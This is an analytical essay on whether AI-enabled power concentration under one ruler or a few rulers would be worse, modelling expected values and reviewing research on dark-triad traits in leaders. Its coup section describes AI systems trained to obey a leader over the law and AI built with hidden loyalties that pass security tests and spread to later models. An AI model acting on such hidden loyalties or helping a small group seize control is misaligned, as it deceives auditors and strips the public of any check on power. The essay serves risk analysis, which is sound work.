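# Rule by a few versus rule by one in futures with advanced AI

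## One ruler, a few rulers, and how advanced AI could produce either

Aristotle sorted governments by whether one person, a few people or many people rule. Advanced AI makes the difference between one and a few newly important because it could let a single person or a handful of people control a country, or the whole world, without the cooperation of many others. Here, a ruler is a person or a united faction with an independent share of final control over the future. Rule by one means that a single person holds final control and nobody else can remove or overrule them. Rule by a few means that about two to twenty rulers share final control.

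Writers on the subject tend to treat rule by one and rule by a few together. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines the danger as a scenario in which AI lets "a single actor or small group of actors" severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise warns of control by a tiny number of people. Grouping the two outcomes makes sense for somebody trying to prevent both, but not when a decision can shift the odds from one to the other, such as whether a country runs a single national AI project or lets several companies compete.

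The question also assumes obedient AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its controller tells it, whatever the controller's values. If AI systems pursued their own aims and could overpower people, the number of human rulers would hardly matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) as a separate risk from takeover by the AI itself.

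### Why rulers have needed other people

A dictator cannot personally arrest protesters in every town, collect taxes and keep the trains running. He depends on soldiers, police officers, officials and engineers to carry out his orders, and they can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the forces meant to storm the Russian parliament building balked, and the coup collapsed within three days.

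Stead and Hobbs describe this dependence at two levels. Close to the top, a head of state has needed a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might join a plot, and the head of a company has similarly needed a board and senior executives. Further down, ordinary people have had leverage because rulers wanted them as workers, customers and soldiers, and wanted their cooperation in governing. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Somebody has to convince a workforce of that size that its work is at least acceptable. Governments have also had a financial motive to keep people healthy and contented, since such people pay more tax and rebel less.

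Because past rulers depended on other people, they had to pay, persuade or frighten enough of them to keep the state working, and for some policies they couldn't. This dependence didn't make their regimes gentle, since many tyrants found willing helpers.

Obedient AI reduces a ruler's need for other people's cooperation as it takes over each kind of work. An AI system that drafts regulations and reads intercepted messages replaces officials and analysts. Replacing soldiers is harder because it takes autonomous weapons or robots, but a ruler might not need many of them, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a state when the rest of the army stayed in barracks. A ruler who had automated all this work would need nobody's consent to govern. Automation may also give members of a ruling group less power over one another.

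### Three routes to power without a coalition

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, identifies three risk factors that would let one person or a very small group seize control of a state, even an established democracy.

Advanced AI could produce a single ruler by giving the leader of an institution a loyal AI workforce. For example, a government could replace its clerks with AI systems, then its intelligence analysts, and eventually its drone operators, and train those systems to obey the head of state rather than the law. Each step would look like ordinary modernisation, but the head of state would end up commanding an administration and an army in which nobody could resign, leak a document or refuse an illegal order. Because the leader already holds office legally, no conspiracy would be needed until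 very late in the process.

People who hold no public office could use AI systems with hidden loyalties to seize power. The leaders of an AI company could build a system that passes every security test but secretly serves them, then sell it to armies and ministries, where it would act for them when they tried to take control. 80,000 Hours compares such systems to human spies, except that the systems could also plant the same loyalty in the next generation of models. Outside auditors might well miss the hidden loyalty, particularly if the company's AI were much more sophisticated than the auditors' tools.

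The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful systems. Senior people in an AI company or a government could keep for themselves AI that outperforms any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. They would not need to corrupt anyone else's systems in advance. For example, a big enough lead in hacking could let them disable a rival's automated forces all at once, or turn those forces against their owner.

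These factors do not all lead to the same number of rulers. An army trained to obey the head of state produces one ruler almost by definition. If four executives must cooperate to plant a hidden loyalty, each can insist that the system serve all four, though one of them might not notice if it served only the other three. Exclusive access produces one ruler if a single project is far ahead and one person runs it, and several if the leading projects are equally advanced.

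### Who the few might be

The obvious candidates are the heads of the leading AI laboratories and of the states that host them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names politicians and AI company chief executives as examples of the people with the most power over how superintelligence develops. Military commanders are also candidates where they directly control autonomous weapons. Suppliers of computing capacity and chips might be too. Stead and Hobbs note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

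How many of these people would share control depends partly on how close the leading developers are when AI becomes powerful enough to rule with. In mid-2026 they were close. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead in turn through June 2026, each for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

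In some of those changes, a company overtook its own model. In Epoch AI's table of frontier models, the top score passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The race was close, but OpenAI led for about four-fifths of that period, losing and regaining the lead four times. The latest change of leader is doubtful, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores less than a point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, well within the margin of error, and an earlier edition of the same index had them the other way round.

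The table below shows each developer's best score among models released by 2 August 2026. The last column converts the gap between that score and the top score into months, using the rate at which the frontier has advanced since September 2024, 14 points a year.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | under 1 |
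| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 7 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7 |

Eight developers in two countries were within about eight months of one another. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

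Today's closeness between AI projects is better evidence of how a contest for power would start than of how it would end. Companies already use some models they have not released, so public scores may misstate the real gaps. More importantly, the first project to automate AI research could enter a loop in which AI improves AI, and 80,000 Hours thinks this could turn a modest lead into a lasting one if competitors are far enough behind when it begins. A seven-month gap, though small in an ordinary industry, might then be decisive. The loop might also stall and let competitors catch up. Whatever the scores, a government could reduce the number of contenders by merging the projects under its own control.

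### Three forms of rule by a few

Rule by a few is easiest to picture as several people jointly controlling one AI system, which acts only on instructions that a majority of them, or all of them, approve. A member who objects can vote against a decision, and can block it if approval must be unanimous, but has no AI of their own to fall back on.

By contrast, rival rulers with separate AI systems each have their own AI workforce, territory and weapons, just as nuclear powers now have their own arsenals. They can ignore one another, bargain or fight, and a ruler who dislikes a proposal can act alone with whatever they control.

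A committee can also have a dominant member, so that power is shared mostly on paper. 80,000 Hours tells an invented story in which a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the US government, afraid of China, consolidates all American AI development under a secret council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 the systems of Apex and a second company, Paradox, draft most proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches the other members. The executives could seize the council outright, but they have no reason to, because for most purposes one or two of the nine members are already in charge.

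Even where no member dominates, the number of rulers can be a poor guide to how varied their values are. Five senior officials of one administration might belong to the same party, owe their positions to a leader who picked them for loyalty, and have spent years agreeing with each other as part of their jobs. The heads of two rival governments with different religions and histories are a smaller group, but they very likely differ more in what they want. If the hope is that at least one ruler will care about something the others neglect, the number of independent value systems is what matters.

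Statisticians face a similar problem when the people in a survey resemble one another, and a formula of theirs gives a feel for the size of the effect. If *n* people have values with an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they count for about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With an invented correlation of 0.8, the five officials count for 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Two rival leaders with a correlation of 0.1 count for 2 / 1.1, or about 1.8. Nobody has measured such correlations for real rulers, and a person's values do not reduce to a single number, so this is an illustration and no more. It does show how adding colleagues from the same circle can add almost nothing. The point applies to the laboratories too: the leaders of three American AI companies may have more in common with one another than any of them has with a general in Beijing.

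### Comparing futures

How much a ruler loses by sharing control depends on what the ruler values. If the ruler's values are linear, twice the resources are always worth twice as much. Someone who wants as many happy beings as possible to exist might value 10 per cent of the world's resources at 10 units, 20 per cent at 20 units and all of them at 100. If the ruler's values are satiable, extra resources soon add little. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life, a safe family and a flourishing home town might value 1 per cent of the resources at 95 units, 10 per cent at 99 and all of them at 100.

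If both people were offered a coin toss for the whole world instead of a guaranteed half, the person with linear values would be indifferent, because half the world is worth 50 units and the toss is worth 50 on average. The person with satiable values should refuse, because half the world gives them more than 99 units. Many real people are presumably a mixture, easily satisfied about their own comfort but much less so about a cause or a religion.

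The average in that example is an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. We can judge whole futures morally in the same way, on a scale where 100 is the best achievable future and 0 is no better than an empty universe. A 30 per cent chance of a future worth 80 and a 70 per cent chance of one worth 10 have an expected value of 24 + 7, or 31. A future can also be worth less than 0, as it might be if a ruler created suffering on a vast scale. A 10 per cent chance of a future worth −200 takes 20 points off the total, which can offset much of the value contributed by better outcomes.

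People disagree about whether rule by a few has a much higher expected value than rule by one. Those who think it does argue that each additional ruler is another chance that somebody in power has good values, and that such a person could bargain for a great deal even when outnumbered. Researchers at Forethought have even estimated which number of rulers would be best. Some put more weight on the idea that even selfish rulers would stop one another's worst projects. Sceptics can reply that five people who fought their way to the top of the same system are too alike for the number to matter much, and that the large gains come only when hundreds or millions have a say. Others think rivals would threaten each other, race and perhaps go to war, which could make rule by a few worse than rule by one. Shared rule also might not last, because one of the rulers might find a way to remove the others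 and rule alone.

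## The chance that at least one ruler has good values

If one person in five would use absolute power well, a single ruler picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of being good, while a group of five has a 67 per cent chance of including at least one good ruler. Comparing only these chances makes rule by a few look better than it is, because a lone good ruler in a group of five controls only a fifth of the resources.

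### Equal shares and no deals

Suppose that each of *N* rulers gets an equal share of the world's resources and spends it as they like, without making any deals. Suppose also that each ruler has a 20 per cent chance of having good values, and that the value of the future, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the share of resources held by good rulers. A single ruler then produces a future worth 1 with a probability of 20 per cent and a future worth 0 otherwise, for an expected value of 0.20. With five rulers, on average one is good and controls a fifth of the resources, so the expected value is again 0.20. It is the same for any number of rulers.

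Adding rulers changes the spread of outcomes but not the expected share of control held by good people. With five rulers instead of one, the chance that good people control nothing falls from 80 per cent to 33 per cent, but the chance that they control everything falls from 20 per cent to about 1 in 3,000. The standard deviation of their share drops from 0.40 with one ruler to 0.18 with five and 0.09 with twenty. A cautious person might give up some expected value for this narrower spread, but somebody who cares only about expected value has no reason to.

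Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that concentrated power makes it less likely that anybody in power holds the correct moral view, and therefore less likely that trade and compromise will lead to a very good future. When MacAskill and Moorhouse summarised the essay online in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a reader posting as OscarD commented that the conclusion was right but possibly for the wrong reason. A small group drawn at random is more likely to contain nobody with the correct view, but it is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of such people. Concentration is worse in expectation only if value rises less than proportionally with the share of power these people hold, for example if their holding 10 per cent is less than ten times as good as their holding 1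 per cent. MacAskill replied that this was the argument they had meant.

### When a small share does much of the good

An invented example, whose figures come from nobody in that exchange, shows how much difference this can make. Each ruler still has a 20 per cent chance of being good, but the value of the future is the square root of the share in good hands. One good ruler out of five then gives a future worth 0.45 instead of 0.20, and two give one worth 0.63. Weighted by the probability of each number of good rulers, the expected value with five rulers is about 0.36, compared with 0.20 for a single ruler. It would be 0.27 with two rulers and 0.43 with twenty, and it could not exceed 0.45 with any number, so most of the available gain comes from the first few rulers.

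The main reason to expect a curve of this shape is that a good ruler with a small share may be able to trade for a great deal that the others hardly care about. But some ways of sharing power bend the curve the other way. Suppose five rulers jointly control one AI system and decide by majority vote how to use everything. Good rulers get their way only if there are at least three of them, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. The expected value is therefore 0.06, and a single ruler would be more than three times better. Majority voting helps only when more than half of the potential rulers are good. Forethought warns of a milder problem, that a majority could ban something it has little use for but a minority values highly. So whether a second, third or fourth ruler adds anything depends on what a good ruler can do when outnumbered.

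Moorhouse added in the comments that if good things have diminishing returns, the returns on bad things probably diminish less, so the harm done by extra rulers could grow along with the benefit. He also suggested that extra trading partners might help a ruler even if that ruler's values are linear, though he said he hadn't thought this through.

### A model with three types of ruler

The square root is used only for convenience. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) instead derives a curve from assumptions about what different rulers want, using a model it credits to MacAskill.

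In the model, bodhisattvas are people devoted to the correct values, who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with societies of diverse, flourishing beings. The name comes from the Buddhist figures who put off their own release from suffering to help others. "Correct" values are those the writer would endorse after careful reflection, and Forethought assumes that they are linear. A reader with different morals can substitute their own ideal, although the numbers might then change.

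Rivals want resources just as much as bodhisattvas do, but for incompatible ends. They might want to keep space pristine, or to fill it with copies of themselves. They might also want flourishing, but of a kind that bodhisattvas consider nearly worthless. Easygoers have satiable values. A typical easygoer might want a pleasant human civilisation across the Milky Way and not care what happens in other galaxies.

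In the model, the resources of space are auctioned after AI has transformed the economy. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, but the galaxies further out stay cheap, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. There are billions of these distant galaxies, so whoever gets them determines nearly all the value of the future. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, each with the same budget, the future is worth *B* / (*B* + *R*). If everybody is an easygoer, the future is worth roughly 0 by the bodhisattvas' standard, even if life in the Milky Way is pleasant.

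If one of five rulers is a bodhisattva and the other four are easygoers, the future would be worth 0.20 under equal shares and no deals. In the auction, the bodhisattva gets almost everything outside the neighbourhood, and the future is worth close to 1. A second bodhisattva would add almost nothing. If one of the easygoers were a rival instead, the value would fall to 0.50. The first good ruler therefore contributes far more than a fifth of the total, which is the condition OscarD identified.

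The expected value for a group of any size follows in two steps. Let *p* be the probability that a ruler is a bodhisattva and *q* the probability that a ruler is a rival, and draw each ruler independently. The chance that all *N* are easygoers is (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ, and the future is then worth about 0. Otherwise at least one ruler wants the distant galaxies. Each ruler who wants them is a bodhisattva with probability *p* / (*p* + *q*), and this is true however many of them there are, so bodhisattvas get that fraction of the galaxies on average. Multiplying the fraction by the chance that somebody wants the galaxies gives

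expected value = *p* / (*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ]

As *N* grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1 and the expected value levels off at *p* / (*p* + *q*). Forethought gives this limit and plots the curve for when one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another one in 10,000 is a rival. The figures in the table below come from applying the formula to small groups, with bodhisattvas and rivals equally common, and are not Forethought's.

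| Bodhisattvas (and rivals) | 1 ruler | 2 rulers | 5 rulers | 20 rulers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

If bodhisattvas are rare, five rulers are five times as good as one, but the value is still tiny. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, it would take about 3,500 rulers to get halfway to the ceiling. If a quarter of people are bodhisattvas, five rulers are less than twice as good as one, yet the gain is 0.23, or almost a quarter of the value of the best achievable future. Going from one ruler to five adds the most, about 0.27, when roughly one person in six is a bodhisattva and one in six a rival. Two people could therefore agree on the model and still disagree about whether rule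 by a few is "much better", because one is thinking of the ratio and the other of the difference. A choice between gambles should depend on the difference.

All these gains depend on the auction or something like it. If the rulers can't make deals, the expected value stays at *p* however many there are, as it did under equal shares. With *p* and *q* at one in four and an even chance that deals work, five rulers would give an expected value of about 0.37, so half the gain disappears.

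Forethought thinks that dropping the assumption that the correct values are linear would probably strengthen the case for diversity. A simple version of the formula supports this. If a small share of resources is enough to satisfy the correct values almost fully, the outcome depends only on whether at least one ruler is good, not on how many others share power. If one person in four is good, the probability of at least one good ruler is 0.25 with a single ruler and 0.76 with five.

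### How rare good rulers might be

Everything now turns on *p*. Forethought estimates it by multiplying three guesses about people alive today:

- Between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people have a strong enough commitment to spend most of their resources on doing the most good they can.
- Between 10 and 50 per cent of those people would reflect on their values in the right way.
- Between 1 and 100 per cent of the people who pass both tests start from the right moral intuitions.

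Multiplying the optimistic ends of the three estimates gives one in four, and multiplying the pessimistic ends gives one in a million. A range that wide is closer to a guess than a measurement, and Forethought describes it as very rough. The top looks high, because it requires half of humanity to devote most of their resources to doing good, and very few rich people do that now. But the bottom requires all three pessimistic guesses to be right at once.

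One way to use such a range is to treat every order of magnitude in it as equally likely and take the average. If rivals are as common as bodhisattvas, the expected value is then about 0.02 for one ruler, 0.06 for five and 0.12 for twenty. More than nine-tenths of the figure for five comes from the top quarter or so of the range, where at least one person in a hundred is a bodhisattva. So the case for a few rulers, on this argument alone, depends mostly on good people being fairly common. If they are much rarer than one in a hundred, a handful of rulers will almost certainly not include one, and only sharing power among far more people would help.

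It is just as uncertain how common rivals are. Forethought thinks it plausible that *q* is in the same region as *p*, because rivals and bodhisattvas share the unusual trait of caring how people use distant galaxies. But in MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay, Forethought makes the less encouraging guess that if one person in a thousand turned out to be altruistic, altruists would make up only about one in a hundred of the people with roughly linear values. That implies that about a tenth of all people have linear values, nearly all of them for purposes other than altruism. The formula would then give 0.001 for one ruler, 0.004 for five, and no more than 0.01 even for a million. Five rulers would still be four times as good as one, but rivals would take almost everything in either case.

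Some people would put *p* much higher than any of these figures. When MacAskill and Moorhouse circulated drafts of the essay, a surprising number of readers thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and then bringing it about. If nearly everybody would end up with the correct values given time and superintelligent advice, one ruler would do almost as well as five. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that so many people would agree. Good advice can correct factual mistakes and errors of logic, but people start from different intuitions and have different ideas of what counts as sensible reflection. A ruler might also understand the argument's conclusion and not want to act on it. Politicians today mostly choose advisers who already agree with them.

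The estimate of *p* also concerns ordinary people, and rulers are not a random sample of them. Coups and other routes to concentrated power favour the ruthless, as Forethought acknowledges, and OscarD made a similar remark about people who seek power. Suppose that a quarter of potential rulers are rivals but only one in twenty is a bodhisattva. The expected value is then 0.05 with one ruler and 0.14 with five. Such selection lowers both values and narrows the difference between them from 0.23 to 0.09, although the ratio of the second to the first rises.

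### Rulers who resemble one another

The formula treats the rulers as independent draws, like five people picked by lottery from all of humanity. Forethought calls this a major limitation of its modelling, especially for small groups, which are likely to be close-knit.

Suppose *p* and *q* are both one in four, and there is an 80 per cent chance that all five rulers are of the same type and a 20 per cent chance that they are independent. If they are all of one type, the group is no better than a single ruler and the expected value is 0.25. If they are independent, it is 0.48. The weighted average is about 0.30, so the correlation removes about four-fifths of the gain from having five rulers. The group is worth about as much as 1.3 independent rulers, close to the earlier figure of 1.2 for five officials of one administration.

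Similarity among rulers also reduces the chance that at least one of them has rare values. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, five rulers whose values are independent are five times as likely as a single ruler to include one, but only 1.8 times as likely if there is an 80 per cent chance that all five are alike.

In these calculations, rulers are similar if they are of the same type, whether bodhisattva, rival or easygoer. People can be alike in most other ways and still differ in type. Five executives who went to the same universities and vote for the same party might include one who wants to fill the galaxies with happy beings and four who want a nice house and a place in history. Similarity is also distinct from quality. A laboratory whose staff talk constantly about the far future might produce more bodhisattvas than the general public does, and more rivals as well. Its leaders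 could then be unusually good or unusually bad as a group, and each additional leader would add little to the chance that at least one has good values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people whose values are similar now might not stay similar. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Nobody has yet reflected on their values for long by the standards of what AI might make possible. Forethought argues that with advanced technology, people who began almost alike could alter their own minds in different ways and listen to AI advisers with different training and personalities. OscarD modelled reflection as a random walk in which every view starts at the same point and drifts independently. The average distance between two views then grows with the square root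 of time and is always about 1.4 times the average distance of either view from the start.

If that picture is right, five colleagues might eventually count as five independent rulers. But the drift that makes them independent would also carry most of them away from the correct values, assuming those values are a small target, so it could lower *p* while raising the effective number of rulers. The rulers may also not become independent in practice. Committee members who share one AI system would probably take advice from it, and a group that divides up the galaxies in its first year will do so with the values it had when it took power.

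It therefore matters a great deal where an additional ruler comes from. When *p* and *q* are both one in four, and a leader brings in four colleagues with an 80 per cent chance that all five are alike, the expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.30. If the leader instead has to share power with one independent outsider, it rises to 0.38.

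## The chance that a cruel or reckless ruler decides the outcome

A larger group is more likely to include a good ruler, but also more likely to include a terrible one. Suppose that each potential ruler has a 5 per cent chance of being malevolent, meaning that they would use great power to make other people suffer, and that these chances are independent. A group of five then has about a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one malevolent member, but only about a 0.12 per cent chance of having a malevolent majority. Five rulers could therefore be more than four times as dangerous as one if any member can act alone, or about forty times safer if acting requires a majority.

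### What a malevolent member can do alone

If several rulers jointly control one AI system that follows the majority's instructions, a malevolent member of a group of five needs two allies. Majority voting keeps people of any rare type from getting their way, so it is a very good rule when the rare people are malevolent, although it was a bad one when the rare people were good.

A joint system might instead require unanimity. The group would then set out to be cruel only if all five rulers were malevolent, which is true of about one in 3 million groups. However, each member could also veto a decision, and 23 per cent of groups have at least one malevolent member. The harm a veto does depends on what happens when the rulers fail to agree. A veto does little harm if ordinary life carries on without a decision. But if the group has to approve food supplies for a dependent population every year,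 one member could starve millions of people by voting no.

Rival rulers with separate AI systems can mostly do as they like with their own shares of the world. On average, malevolent rulers then hold 5 per cent of the world's resources however many rulers there are, so if the suffering they cause is proportional to what they control, the number of rulers doesn't change the expected amount. But it may not be proportional, because a ruler with a grudge against one people needs only the territory where that people lives, which could fall within a fifth of the world. If suffering rises with the square root of the share, five rulers cause about twice as much expected suffering as one.

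Separate AI systems could also give each ruler the means to destroy everything, if weapons outpaced defences. One malevolent ruler would then be enough to cause that destruction, so the risk would be the full 23 per cent.

The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes.

| With 5% of potential rulers malevolent | 1 ruler | 3 rulers | 5 rulers | 9 rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is malevolent (enough to veto, or to destroy everything) | 5% | 14% | 23% | 37% |
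| A majority are malevolent | 5% | 0.7% | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| All are malevolent (needed for cruelty under unanimity) | 5% | 0.01% | 0.00003% | almost 0 |
| Average share of resources in malevolent hands | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A committee with a dominant member works much like rule by one, whatever its written rules. If character doesn't affect who becomes dominant, the risk that the dominant member is malevolent is 5 per cent. If a malevolent member would always scheme their way into that position, the risk is 23 per cent, because one malevolent member on the committee is then enough.

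All these effects are weaker when the rulers are similar. If there is an 80 per cent chance that all five are the same type, the probability of a malevolent majority rises from 0.12 per cent to 4 per cent, nearly as high as for a single ruler. The probability that at least one is malevolent falls from 23 per cent to about 9 per cent.

### Colleagues who go along

The figures for majority voting assume that every ruler who is not malevolent votes against cruelty. Some might not care, or might trade their vote for something that mattered more to them.

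Suppose 5 per cent of potential rulers are malevolent and another 20 per cent would go along with whatever a malevolent colleague proposed. The chance that a group of five contains a malevolent member with enough support for a majority is then about 5.2 per cent, slightly more than the 5 per cent risk from a single ruler. If only 10 per cent would go along, the chance is 1.9 per cent, and if 30 per cent would, it is 9.2 per cent. Majority voting among five rulers is therefore safer than a single ruler only if fewer than about one in five potential rulers would go along. Requiring unanimity reduces the risk much further. Even if 20 per cent would go along, a malevolent member gets everyone's agreement only about 0.07 per cent of the time.

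This matters more than the exact rate of malevolence, because indifference to strangers is presumably far more common than a wish to hurt them.

### Rulers who could destroy everything

Forethought adds a fourth type, the destroyer, to its model of bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers. If even one ruler is a destroyer, the future is worth zero. Otherwise, its value is the same as in the original model.

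A destroyer might start a race to grab space that wasted most of the resources there, perhaps because they valued expanding as fast as possible for its own sake. Or they might set off false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would wipe out everything it reached. A reckless ruler might also become a destroyer without wanting destruction, by risking it to extort concessions.

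Forethought estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely, though it calls this a wild guess. Under that estimate, adding rulers raises the expected value of the future until there are about 10,000 of them, then lowers it. A small group probably has no bodhisattva, so a destroyer would have little value to ruin, and each new member mainly adds a chance of gaining a bodhisattva. Once the group is large enough that it probably includes bodhisattvas, each new member mainly adds to the risk of losing everything.

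On those guesses, destroyers hardly affect the choice between one ruler and five. Even at the highest rate, a group of five contains a destroyer only once in about 2,000 cases. The guesses concern people in general, though, and rulers might be worse. If *d* is the probability that a ruler is a destroyer, the earlier formula becomes

expected value = *p* / (*p* + *q*) × [(1 − *d*)ᴺ − (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)ᴺ]

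In the favourable case, a quarter of potential rulers are bodhisattvas and a quarter are rivals. Without destroyers, the expected value is 0.48 with five rulers and 0.25 with one. If 5 per cent of potential rulers are destroyers, the expected value with five rulers falls to 0.38, which is still well above 0.25. However, the best group size becomes four, and twenty rulers would do worse than one. Five rulers would become worse than one only if destroyers made up about one in eight potential rulers.

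Valuing the ruined future at zero is generous, because a malevolent ruler might leave behind something worse than an empty universe. If a single destroyer produced a future as bad as the best one is good, worth −1, and 5 per cent of rulers were destroyers, the expected value would be 0.15 with five rulers and 0.20 with one. If only 1 per cent were destroyers, it would be 0.41 with five rulers and 0.24 with one. Rule by a few therefore does worse in this comparison only if one member can ruin everything and more than about one in eight rulers is a destroyer, or one in 25 if the ruined future is worth −1 instead of zero.

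Forethought thinks the first of those conditions is unlikely to hold. In the most plausible scenario, the rulers have spread across space and one of them secretly prepares the destruction too far away for the others to notice in time. But the others would very likely foresee this danger, and they could refuse to let anybody leave the solar system without verifiable commitments. That seems a reasonable answer when the rulers are few and about equally advanced, since each has only a handful of others to inspect. It is less reassuring if one of them has a large technological lead, or if a weapon that works on Earth comes first.

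### The kind of person who seizes power

How likely a ruler is to be malevolent depends on how people come to rule. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) points out that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and expects whoever takes over to come from the bad end of the range. He thinks the person who seizes power might be "a pretty self-obsessed dark-triad kind of person". Psychologists use "dark triad" for three traits that often go together: narcissism (grandiosity and a craving for admiration), psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and lack of remorse) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people).

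Davidson also gives reasons to expect weaker selection for bad goals. Discussing AI takeover, he says that whether somebody seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's rights, and only somewhat on what they want in the long run. The same should be true of a human plotter. A coup selects strongly for people willing to break the rules, who include sadists but also people convinced that they alone can save the world. And some callous people behave badly because it benefits them, which might no longer be the case once their power was secure.

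The most likely plotters run AI projects, states or armies, as Forethought notes, so research on executives and politicians is relevant. For executives, the link with psychopathy is weak. An analysis of 92 studies by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, reported by Medical Xpress (2018), found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders. When the researchers looked at men and women separately, they explained in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, it was men with these tendencies who were more likely to become leaders. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another analysis of past studies, found that narcissists were also more likely to become leaders but no more effective in the role, and that their greater extraversion could explain why they were more likely to become leaders.

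Even a weak link between a dark trait and gaining power among ordinary managers can matter a great deal among world rulers. Suppose the trait has a correlation of only 0.1 with whatever wins people power, and world rulers are five standard deviations above average in whatever wins power, a level reached by about one person in 3.5 million. Their average on the dark trait would be only half a standard deviation above the general average, but 6.6 per cent of them would score at least two standard deviations above the general average, compared with 2.3 per cent of all people. This assumes that the pattern among managers stays linear far beyond the range of people studied, which it may not.

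In politics, some of the selection happens before anyone votes. *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition* (Peterson and Palmer, 2019) found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism were more likely to have political ambitions, enjoy campaigning and expect to win. *Do we only have narcissists to choose from?*, a nationally representative American study, found that narcissistic people were more likely to run for office, though it measured narcissism by asking people whether they were narcissists.

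The differences are largest for leaders who try to concentrate power. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020) compared 14 elected leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán, with 143 other candidates from elections around the world. Scholars of each country's politics rated the candidates' personality traits from 0 to 4. The 14 leaders averaged 3.05 for psychopathy, and the other candidates averaged 2.15. The gap shrank to half a point when the leaders were compared only with right-wing candidates.

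These ratings come from people who had watched the leaders in public life, about six per candidate, and who leaned somewhat to the left. A scholar who has seen a president threaten judges will probably rate him as callous for that reason, so part of the gap may only reflect the fact that he is an autocrat. This problem is common in the field. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies of dark traits in politicians, of which 80 per cent relied at least partly on ratings by third parties. Only 17.5 per cent involved the politicians themselves. People who seize power seem likely to be more callous than average, but we can't tell from this evidence by how much.

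### Seizing power alone or with others

Plotters who must trust one another to take power have a reason to keep out anyone likely to betray them. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, described an analysis of many studies in which people with more psychopathic traits did their jobs less well, helped their organisations less and harmed them more. Landay and her colleagues found that employees strongly disliked bosses with these traits. A plotter with such traits might therefore have trouble recruiting generals. But Forethought points out that AI systems loyal to one leader would remove the need for human supporters, and with it this check on the leader's character. A person who takes power alone may therefore be more dangerous than the typical member of a group that takes it together.

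How much this helps again depends on what one member can do. Suppose that 10 per cent of people who seize power alone are malevolent. If any one member could destroy everything, a group of five would be as safe as a lone ruler only if each member had about a 2 per cent chance of being malevolent, so the plotters would have to screen out four in five malevolent people. If the group decided by majority vote and no member went along with malevolent colleagues, it would be at least as safe as a lone ruler without any screening.

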